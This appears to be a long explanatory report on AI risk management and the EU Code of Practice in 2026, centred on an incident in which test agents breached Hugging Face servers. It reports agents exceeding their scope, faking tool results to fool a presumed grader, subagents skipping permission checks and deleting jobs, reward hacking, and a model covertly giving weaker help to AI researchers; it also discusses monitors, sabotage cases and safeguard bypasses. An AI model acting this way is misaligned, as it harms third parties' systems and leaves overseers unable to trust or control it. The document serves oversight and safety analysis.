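The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained access to credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agents also used other companies' services and attacked OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

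OpenAI connected its agents with the attack 23 days after the June alert. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) criticizes OpenAI's monitoring for failing to alert the researchers running the test. That is true of the attack, but staff had already traced the June alert to this benchmark. When tests resumed, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why the message board mattered. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

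Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on the assessment by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how to fool a scorer, which they assumed would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. The usual explanation had been that they wanted to steal the test's answers, but they could already produce the correct answer to any task without exploiting the intended flaw. According to Greenblatt (2026), they developed this trick within four hours.

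OpenAI was not using such a scorer. An agent could have passed just by submitting the answer it had worked out, and the test would have recorded this as hacking skill. The agents knew they were taking a test and recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. Knowing that it is being tested therefore doesn't reliably make a model behave better.

Wijk and colleagues found faked tool results in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. As far as the investigators could tell, these were all small experiments. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile using what the organisations have published. Either way, testers who rely on trajectories should record an agent's actions somewhere the agent can't reach.

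The investigation lasted only six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Testing with safeguards reduced

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters that block hacking requests, because otherwise the test would partly have measured the filters instead of the agents' hacking ability. But some of its most capable hacking agents then ran with unusually weak protection, in an environment that still had a route to real systems.

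Testers should remove only the safeguards that lower the score they are trying to measure, such as filters and trained refusals. Strict isolation from other networks does not have to lower the score, and neither does a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and alerts a person without interrupting the test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

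Elicitation itself added to the danger. OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can buy, and agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. Impossible tasks made this worse. The 198 of 898 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Testers should check for impossible tasks beforehand and give agents an acceptable way to report that they can't finish. This still matters for ExploitGym, since Anthropic reported results on it in September.

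OpenAI later found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the scaffold and instructions from OpenAI's products. The July test is therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would attack infrastructure, but it is much better evidence about the risks inside a company that regularly runs strong models with their safeguards off.

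Since the incident, OpenAI has required high-risk tests to run in isolated virtual machines with two independent layers of network control and no direct or indirect internet access. It now also monitors its leading models' reasoning during training and evaluations, with staff on call day and night, and is building tools to stop a whole class of tests at once. OpenAI expects the staff on call to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The alert on 27 June was genuine, so under this rule staff would have been expected to pause the test two weeks before the attack.

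## Choosing safeguards and testing whether they work

If a model tests above the level of risk its provider has decided to accept, the provider has to add safeguards before going ahead. Commitment 5 of the Code requires these safeguards to suit how the provider releases the model and to withstand attempts to defeat them. For example, a filter on the provider's servers is no protection once the provider publishes the weights, because anyone can then run the model without it.

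Samwald and colleagues give examples of suitable safeguards but leave the choice to the provider. The table lists the main safeguards by the stage at which they act, from training to withdrawal.

| Safeguard | Main risk it reduces | Cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Harmful tendencies, such as cheating or helping criminals | Slower development; refusals of honest requests | Faulty training tasks can teach the opposite, and further training can undo it |
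| Filters on inputs and outputs | Misuse and prompt injection | Interruptions to harmless work | Unusual requests can get past them |
| Limits on tools and permissions | Damage from mistakes and hijacking | The agent can do less | Users tend to add permissions over time |
| Isolated execution | Escape and damage to outside systems | Constant configuration | One wrong setting or unknown flaw can open a way out |
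| Human approval | Irreversible actions | Staff time | People approve without reading |
| Monitoring | Harm that builds up or that other safeguards miss | Computing power, staff and privacy | The alarm may come after the damage |
| Staged access | Misuse by unknown users | Honest users wait or go without | Criminals can steal a vetted user's account |
| Withdrawal | Risks that emerge after release | Every user loses the model | Nobody can recall published weights |

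Providers usually combine several safeguards. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If they share a weakness, far more will. Anthropic found that its hacking tests before July 2026 had relied largely on a single safeguard, the configuration of the test environment.

### Training and filters

Training affects a model wherever it runs, including in products the provider never sees, but its effectiveness depends on the quality of the training tasks. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training. The model had learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, and it was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults.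 Some faulty environments stayed in use too long because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Training can also weaken other safeguards. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in a fraction of its runs, which could teach a model to hide its thinking from the monitors that read this reasoning.

Filters, or classifiers, are smaller models that check requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company makes them block many requests that are probably harmless. Most tricks get a user only slightly past a filter, so if the filter also blocks a wide band of harmless requests around the dangerous ones, the user still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic made this band wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which meant that honest users had more harmless requests blocked.

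### An agent that reads email and makes payments

Consider a small wholesaler that asks an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. As first set up, the agent can read and send all the company's email, delete messages, add payees and pay anyone up to the balance of the bank account. A stranger who hides instructions in an invoice could try to use any of these powers. The wholesaler could reduce them as follows:

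| Permission | New setting |
|---|---|
| Read email | Accounts inbox only |
| Delete email or change forwarding rules | Removed, because the task doesn't need it and a hijacked agent could use it to hide evidence |
| Send email | Free for replies to listed suppliers; approval for anyone else |
| Add a payee or change bank details | Approval, after a phone call to a number already on file |
| Pay a listed supplier | Free up to €500 per payment, €1,000 per supplier per day and €5,000 per day in total; approval above that |
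| Change these limits | Removed |

The bank or the payment software should enforce the limits, since an agent may disregard an instruction in its prompt. The wholesaler can also isolate the part of the system that reads strangers' text. For example, an agent on a closed-off machine could read the invoices and pass a simple payment program only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. Planted text could still corrupt one of those figures, but it could not give the bank a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolation as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

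Some risk remains. A dishonest supplier, or a criminal who has taken over a supplier's mailbox, could send two false invoices for €499 every day without triggering an approval. If staff check the account only after five working days, losses could reach almost €5,000 to that supplier and up to €25,000 in total. A daily check would reduce these figures to about €1,000 and €5,000. The agent might also reveal one supplier's prices in a reply to another, which no payment limit would prevent.

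### Approval fatigue

The wholesaler could instead require approval for every email and payment. With 40 invoices a day, that might mean 80 requests, and people soon stop reading them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measures how often people catch dangerous commands when an agent asks for permission. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

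Requiring both checks would have helped little. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them, so the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The commands that got past the classifier were probably also harder for people to spot.

Real users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents. It therefore makes sense to ask people about a few plans and consequential actions instead of every command. However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and a careful developer might do better than the testers, who were not protecting their own work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

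Even if the wholesaler's revised settings produce only four approval requests a day, the firm shouldn't assume that approval stops every fraud. If a tired employee catches one false payee in seven, the other six get paid. The phone call is a better safeguard than the approval button because the employee has to get information from outside the agent. The approval screen should also show the payee's details from the bank's records, since the agent's summary may be wrong.

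### How to test a safeguard

Appendix 3.3 of the Code requires providers to test their safeguards, including against people trying to defeat them. The more a release decision depends on a particular safeguard, the more thorough its tests must be. Providers must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has got around it or switched it off, and how likely its effectiveness is to change.

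A safeguard can fail because it isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Finding the gap required checking which conversations passed through the filters, because testing their accuracy would not have revealed it.

Anthropic has published a useful before-and-after test of whether attacks can circumvent auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic the ones that succeeded. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo repeated the test, partly with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

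On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. For example, if the old version had missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would catch 60 of those and miss about 18 others. A retest that used only the earlier failures would have shown the improvement but not the new misses. Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the classifier, so 7% is not an estimate of how often it fails in ordinary use.

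A high success rate against one known technique is weaker evidence, because it doesn't cover techniques that nobody has reported yet. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

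Bypasses also differ greatly in seriousness, so counting them is not enough. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft scale that scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

The chance that a safeguard will weaken is the hardest to estimate, but providers can look for trends. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that let some commands run without asking for approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. An approval step that protected most users when the provider tested it might protect only a minority a few months later.

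Attackers also get better tools. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares an automated attack system with the company's bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding ways past its biological weapons filters. The comparison paired eight questions with three generations of filters. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. A provider with such a system can retest its filters after every change. It should also assume that well-funded attackers will eventually build their own, and test more often.

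### Safeguards inside AI companies

Many safeguards apply only to products, but the models with the widest access are used inside the companies that build them. Two incidents at Anthropic show how much internal checks can matter.

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging or automatically monitoring this employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start subagents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this.

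In the other, Claude tried to stop processes in about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of specialised chips. Auto mode, the default for Claude Code inside Anthropic, flagged the commands before they ran.

Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and wants AI to review the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from the company's published principles for Claude. It aims to reach this "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027 and had not yet done so in October 2026. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its leading agents. It was also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

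Full records would be much better than sampling. According to rud.is, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all took place where it sampled only 0.2% of activity. If that means reading one transcript in 500 at random, reviewers would have a 50% chance of seeing a problem only if about 350 transcripts contained one.

But a complete log has weaknesses. The AI that reads it may miss problems if it has the same blind spots as the agents it is checking. The log would also be a valuable target for spies. A review the next day cannot undo a deletion or retrieve stolen weights, so irreversible actions need a safeguard that blocks them first. The Code's security appendix requires such safeguards. Signatories must reduce the risk of a model copying itself to outside systems, for instance by running it in isolated virtual machines, and must check training data for signs of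 tampering.

Other companies apply safeguards at different points. Besides its new monitoring of training and tests, OpenAI has given Codex an automatic review mode similar to Claude Code's. Google DeepMind's review of a safety case before large-scale internal use can stop a dangerous rollout, but it won't stop one agent from deleting the wrong files a month later. A company that relies heavily on agents needs to decide whether to deploy them before they start, and then check what they do.

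These measures take people away from other work. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

### Monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires providers to keep gathering information until they retire a model, so that they can tell whether its risks are still acceptable. If a provider builds the model into its own products, it must monitor the model there too. The Code's suggested methods include user feedback, incident forms, rewards for reporting flaws, searches of public forums and software repositories, and log analysis that protects privacy. It also suggests monitoring reasoning that the provider hides from users. Providers must also give independent evaluators continued access.

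User complaints and provider monitoring catch different problems. A payment to the wrong supplier may look normal in the provider's logs, so only a complaint will reveal it. But if 50 accounts each make harmless requests that add up to an attack, no single user could report it. Anthropic aims to have a system by January 2027 that can investigate patterns across accounts with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

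This kind of monitoring requires the provider to keep customers' data. Anthropic lets many customers opt for "zero data retention", but Anthropic's *Previous goals* warns that offering this to everyone would greatly hamper the company's efforts to detect misuse. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that those two models came with mandatory 30-day retention of all traffic. Some hospitals and law firms may be unable to accept this requirement. A provider that publishes its weights has no such logs and depends mainly on public sources and what users choose to report.

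The Code also mentions tools that apply across many agents, including ways to identify models, specialised communication protocols and systems for monitoring incidents. The wholesaler's agent could carry an identifier that names the responsible firm and the underlying model. A supplier could use the identifier to report a fault, and a bank could use it to set lower payment limits for agents than for people.

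Identification helps most with honest agents that make mistakes. A criminal can omit the identifier or steal someone else's, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face would have had little reason to disclose who was running them. Websites could refuse agents without an identifier, but that might also shut out small developers. Stronger technical checks would make identifiers harder to forge. Anthropic has built a prototype that verifies whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights, but so far has used it to protect its own systems.

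### Restricting and withdrawing access

Anthropic now sells the same underlying model in two versions. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Anthropic expanded access to its Mythos models in stages. Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the models for defending computer systems, began in April 2026 with about 50 partners. By June, Anthropic was adding about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its hacking-capable models for vetted researchers and partners.

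The same request can come from a scientist or an attacker. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the disease they want to prevent. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone build a biological weapon, so it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. It estimated that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months.

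Critics objected that the safeguards stopped too much harmless work. Silicon Canals complained that a model marketed for scientific research could not explain what a prion (an infectious protein) is and passed the question to a weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic expected them to interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate could be much higher in some fields. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and the safeguards interrupted every one, the overall rate could still be under 5%.

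In August Anthropic reduced these biology interruptions by about 85%. People asking ordinary health and study questions benefited most. Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for much of their work. Verification programmes can help them, but researchers at small or little-known institutions may find it harder to qualify than those at large companies.

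A separate restriction drew stronger criticism. When Fable 5 detected that someone was developing leading language models, it could give less effective help without telling them. Fortune (2026) reported objections from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal altogether.

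Broad, visible blocking is defensible for a short time if the possible harm is catastrophic and the provider keeps narrowing what it blocks. Hidden blocking is much harder to justify, because a safety researcher could unknowingly publish results about a deliberately weakened model, and a customer could not tell a restriction from a fault.

Withdrawing a model restricts all its users at once. The Code expects providers to do this when necessary, but in June 2026 a US government order prompted a withdrawal. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government responded to the Amazon findings by barring foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable 5 became available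 again on 1 July.

*US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that people defending computer systems lost the tool along with any attackers. The suspension may also have had little benefit, since Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit. With better records of who its customers were, Anthropic could have suspended fewer of them, but collecting such records reduces customers' privacy.

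## Writing up the case for release

Once a provider has its test results and safeguards, it must explain in writing why it accepts the risk that remains. Two companies could reach opposite decisions from the same scores, so a reader can't judge from the scores alone whether a release was reasonable.

### Three kinds of document

| | System card | Anthropic's Risk Report | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
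| Purpose | Describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards | Assess the overall risk from the company's models and whether the benefits justify it | Show the regulator why a model's systemic risks are acceptable |
| Timing | With a new model | Every three to six months | By the time the model reaches the EU market, with later updates |
| Readers | The public | Staff, the board and the public, who get a redacted version | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
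| Models covered | Usually one | All public models, and internal ones that add significant risk | Usually one, or several if their assessments depend on each other |

Companies sometimes correct system cards after release, so the list of changes is worth reading. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic corrected one of Claude Opus 4.6's benchmark scores by a tenth of a point. It also reworded its description of a promise to write sabotage risk reports for models above a certain capability, changing "all future models" to "all future frontier models" to match the original commitment. The second change matters more because it affects which models will get a report.

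Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report to explain, alongside test results, how the company decided to continue, to review decisions since the last report to use risky models internally, and to list the safety goals the company missed. The report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. A strong model could come out just after that date, so Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

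### What a Model Report contains

The central part of a Model Report is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The provider must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which this reasoning would fail, how it made its decision, and whether outsiders influenced that decision.

A provider might argue that its coding model can't survive outside the company because the model failed every replication task. The provider could add that this argument would fail if a new scaffold let the model complete half of those tasks. Anyone who later sees such a result will know that the conclusion no longer holds.

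The rest of the report supplies the evidence and context. Samwald and colleagues list the following:

- A description of the model, how the provider developed it and how people use it, including any use in building, overseeing or testing other models.
- The principles the model should follow, the topics on which it should refuse, and its system prompt.
- The provider's scenarios, its assumptions about use, and its estimate of each risk. It must compare the risk with safeguards in place with the risk when testers have brought out the model's full ability.
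- All results relevant to those risks, with the scoring, the elicitation methods and any human baselines.
- At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
- The safeguards, why they are adequate, and their limits. For example, training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to spot.
- Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers.
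- Plans for developing the model over the next six months, including with help from other AI models, how later versions may differ, and what new safeguards they will have.
- Developments that change the wider risk, such as a more efficient design or written reasoning that people find harder to follow.

Random samples prevent a provider from showing only its best examples, but five is very few. If an agent cheats in 2% of runs, the chance that five random runs include any cheating is

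1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%.

The provider must include a random sample of trajectories, along with any others that shaped its view of a risk. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample.

### Deadlines, updates and public summaries

The AI Office should have the full report by the time the model goes on the EU market. The provider may redact only what national security law requires. If the Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim version without delay. The interim version must cover the justification and any changes to the wider risk, but it need not include the test results. Customers could therefore use a model for three weeks before the Office sees the test results behind its release.

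A provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification no longer holds. Possible grounds include a serious incident, a near miss, a new use, or better test methods that show the old results were misleading. Most updates are due within a reasonable time, but if the provider is changing the model, it must reassess the risks and update the report before customers get the change. For instance, if a new tool would let an agent rent servers and so undermine the case against self-replication, the provider must complete both steps before releasing the tool.

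Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if nothing about the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances has changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model qualifies as at least as safe as a suitable reference model. Each update must include a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes, and providers must give it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally.

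Measure 10.1 of the Code requires providers to keep more detailed records for the AI Office, describing the model's architecture, how it fits into larger systems, its evaluations and its safeguards. Providers must keep these records for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and they must also be able to show how they made their main decisions.

Providers have to disclose much less to the public. Under Measure 10.2, they publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A published summary must describe the results and safeguards in broad terms, but the provider may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

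### How to argue that a model is safe

A written case for safety starts with a main claim, such as "this model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage". Smaller claims support it and, if true, make it believable. Each of these needs evidence and a response to the best objections. A reader who rejects one claim can then see how much of the rest depends on it.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 is a good example. It argues that the model posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions, and it supports this with four claims. The first three concern what Anthropic called coherent misaligned goals, meaning dangerous aims that the model pursues consistently across many situations.

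| Claim | Main evidence | Objections Anthropic considered |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Its training methods are unlikely to produce such goals | Similar models in wide use had shown no warning signs | A model might wait for months before acting; someone might have tampered with the training data |
| 2. An audit found no such goals | Simulations, outside tests, and monitoring of early use | The audit could have missed harmful behaviour that appears only in rare situations |
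| 3. The model could not have hidden such goals from the audit | It made careless mistakes, and completed only 18% of hidden side tasks unnoticed | It might recognise tests and behave differently |
| 4. It could not carry out complex secret plans under existing safeguards | It reasoned poorly without writing its thoughts down, and struggled with long projects | It might have underperformed on purpose |

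Anthropic applied these claims to eight pathways to catastrophe. For most of them, it judged how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest actions would be. To ruin safety research through slightly poor work, a model would have to do such work constantly, though each instance would be easy. For this pathway, Anthropic relied mainly on the audit, which should have revealed such frequent misbehavior. To copy itself to an outside server, a model would need to take only a few actions, but they would be hard, so Anthropic gave as much weight to monitoring as to the model's apparent lack of motive.

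The number of actions matters because monitoring was incomplete. For more than 90% of staff, an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands their agents produced. In its largest test, it caught 91% of synthetic attacks. If it checked exactly 10% of commands and caught 91% of the harmful ones it checked, it would flag a single harmful command about 9% of the time, but at least one of 20 independent harmful commands 85% of the time. Actual coverage was somewhat higher because the supervisor also looked at earlier steps in each run. However, it flagged about 10,000 cases a week, and after automatic filtering and summarising, a researcher read only around 20 of them in full. Anthropic had not tested the whole process from start to finish.

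### The weakest step in the Opus 4.6 case

Claim 2 depends heavily on Claim 3, because an audit that finds nothing is poor evidence if the model could have fooled the auditors. Suppose there was a 2% chance before the audit that the model had dangerous goals. If the audit would catch 95% of such models, finding nothing reduces the chance to about 0.1%. If it would catch only half, the chance falls only to about 1%.

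Anthropic had little direct evidence of the true detection rate. The 18% result came from light elicitation without targeted fine-tuning, and there was no human score for comparison. One of the most worrying ways a model could hide is to misbehave so rarely that testers miss it, but still at least once in a large deployment. Anthropic tested for this ability, but it elicited so little from Opus 4.6 that it had no confidence in the results.

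The auditors had also practised on models that Anthropic had deliberately made misaligned. In one exercise, an automated auditor working alone found seven of ten planted quirks. One of the three it missed was a form of deliberately poor research, the behaviour in the first of Anthropic's eight pathways. In other exercises the auditors identified every misaligned model. However, all of these models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and only one major exercise involved misalignment that researchers had worked hard to hide.

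METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts the report's overall conclusion but rates its agreement with Claim 3 as "uncertain", the lowest rating it gives any of the four claims.

One supporting premise later proved wrong. In February, Anthropic had written that it did not directly train models to make their reasoning look a particular way. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's August finding that the reward calculation had been exposed to the model's written reasoning in an estimated 0.2% of Opus 4.6's training episodes. The figure for Mythos Preview was 5.1%, which Anthropic believed had made that model's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring. At 0.2%, the effect on Opus 4.6 was probably small. But Anthropic had stated the premise without reservation, and it had already believed several times that it had removed almost all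 such exposure.

If Claim 3 fails, the case weakens most for the three pathways that depend most on the audit: consistently poor research, tampering with future models' training data, and influencing government decisions. Anthropic rated monitoring as only a weak safeguard against poor research and government influence, but it had other reasons for reassurance, including regular human involvement in its research and limited government use of its models. "Very low" was still a reasonable rating in February, largely because Opus 4.6 made obvious mistakes and seemed poorly suited to sustained deception. That argument becomes weaker as models become more reliable, even if their audits find nothing.

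Anthropic recognised that the case would expire and listed findings that would undermine it. Some were specific, such as a score above 60% on the test of hidden side tasks, or a model working in a high-risk setting where fewer than 25 technical staff could see what it did. Others, such as "major new concerning findings" in an audit, were vaguer. The Code requires a similar list in every Model Report. Specific conditions are much more useful to a regulator because the provider can't easily reinterpret them later.

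### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated the risk of catastrophic misalignment several times, so readers can compare its judgements as the evidence changed. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from models in use that summer as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 almost the same rating in February. In April, it rated the risk with Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. It also admitted errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and thought this standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

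The August Risk Report raised the rating to "low", which Axios attributed to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its models on 30 July. According to Anthropic's later account, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a badly configured test environment could not explain its actions.

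According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its detailed arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. He thought "low" was the lowest rating the company could justify and leaned towards "medium" himself. He objected to "very low" partly because Anthropic had separately rated the risk from misalignment that someone causes on purpose as "low", so the total risk could hardly be lower.

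Mowshowitz also doubted that Anthropic would notice a serious problem, since it had found the three break-ins only through a retrospective review after OpenAI's own incident. He objected to using eight pathways to represent every danger. Anthropic had chosen the pathways and then worked out answers to each, so good answers are little evidence of how it would cope with something unexpected. He still considered catastrophe unlikely in the near term, and he praised Anthropic for disclosing embarrassing failures it could have kept quiet.

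The objection about noticing problems is the most damaging, because so much of the case depends on detection. If Anthropic missed real break-ins by models that were not trying to hide, it has less reason to think it would catch a model that is. The higher rating was a sensible response, though Anthropic could have been more precise. In the same report, it gave numbers for biological weapons, such as a 1% to 10% chance that a given attempt to develop one would succeed. Sabotage by an AI model has no comparable history, but even a wide range would show readers what the company means by "low".

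The ratings also differ slightly in scope. In February, Anthropic counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible cause of sabotage. The August analysis excluded innocent mistakes, according to Mowshowitz. A narrower definition should lower the rating if nothing else changes, so the increase may understate how much Anthropic's view shifted. The August rating describes the situation on 15 July 2026 and does not cover later models such as Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's schedule requires another Risk Report by mid-February 2027.

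### Other companies and what the public can see

OpenAI reports many of its tests for unauthorised actions and deception in system cards, and described the Hugging Face attack in a separate technical report. Google DeepMind's framework relies on written safety cases. These documents differ in structure and timing from Anthropic's Risk Reports, so readers can't easily compare the companies' overall levels of risk. The AI Office can compare them more easily, because all three companies have signed the Code and their Model Reports must cover the same points.

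The public version of a risk report can leave out important evidence. Anthropic's policy allows redactions for legal reasons, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The company promises to mark each redaction and to try to explain it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, so many people could notice and object if the public version were misleading, and they can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

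How much a redaction matters depends on the report. The Opus 4.6 report had five, and METR, which read the redacted passages, found that they had little influence on its conclusions. The August Risk Report may be different. According to Mowshowitz, Claude's own review of that report suggested that Anthropic had completely removed one item from its account of internal monitoring. Mowshowitz thought the item might be worse than the failures Anthropic disclosed, but readers of the public version can't check this.

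### A checklist for readers

1. Is the conclusion specific enough to be wrong, and do the writers define words such as "low"?
2. Which models does the document cover, on what date, and does it include those the company uses only internally?
3. Which claim would do the most damage if it were false, and what direct evidence supports it?
4. How hard did the testers try to bring out the model's abilities, and can readers see random samples as well as chosen examples?
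5. If the model could recognise tests or hide its aims, which safeguards would still work?
6. What findings would overturn the conclusion, and has any of them already occurred?
7. Have the definitions, the scope or the safeguards changed since the previous version?
8. What did the company remove, and has anyone independent read the full text?

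## Evaluation and review by outside experts

A provider designs its own tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model, and it has a financial stake in that decision. Outside experts can partly correct for this conflict of interest, to an extent that depends on their role and what the provider lets them see.

### Testing, reviewing and auditing

People often use "external evaluation" to mean testing, review or auditing, though each checks something different. Suppose a provider argues that its model could not survive outside the company because it fails every replication task. A tester can independently run such tasks on the model. A reviewer can assess whether failing those tasks is a good enough reason to believe the conclusion. An auditor can check that the provider ran the tasks before release, as it promised in its framework.

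| Work | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | What one version did, with a given scaffold and amount of effort | That more effort would not have brought out more; how well the company's internal safeguards work |
| Reviewing a company's reasoning | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and what the company overlooked | Whether the evidence is accurate, unless the reviewer can check it separately |
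| Auditing procedures | Whether the company did what it promised, and on time | Whether the promises were good enough |

A company with a weak framework can pass an audit simply by following that framework. Audits are still useful because, without them, readers have only the company's word that it complied. Anthropic plans to commission such an audit about once a year. The Code requires signatories to check their adherence to their own frameworks at least every 12 months, but they may do so themselves.

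### What the Code requires

Before releasing a model, a signatory must have independent outside evaluators test it for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. Samwald and colleagues allow two exceptions.

One exception covers a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable reference model. The provider must not foresee any scenarios materially different from those for the reference model. The new model must score no higher on light benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and no known feature of its design or safeguards can materially raise the risk. A cheaper version of an older model might qualify, but a new flagship almost certainly would not.

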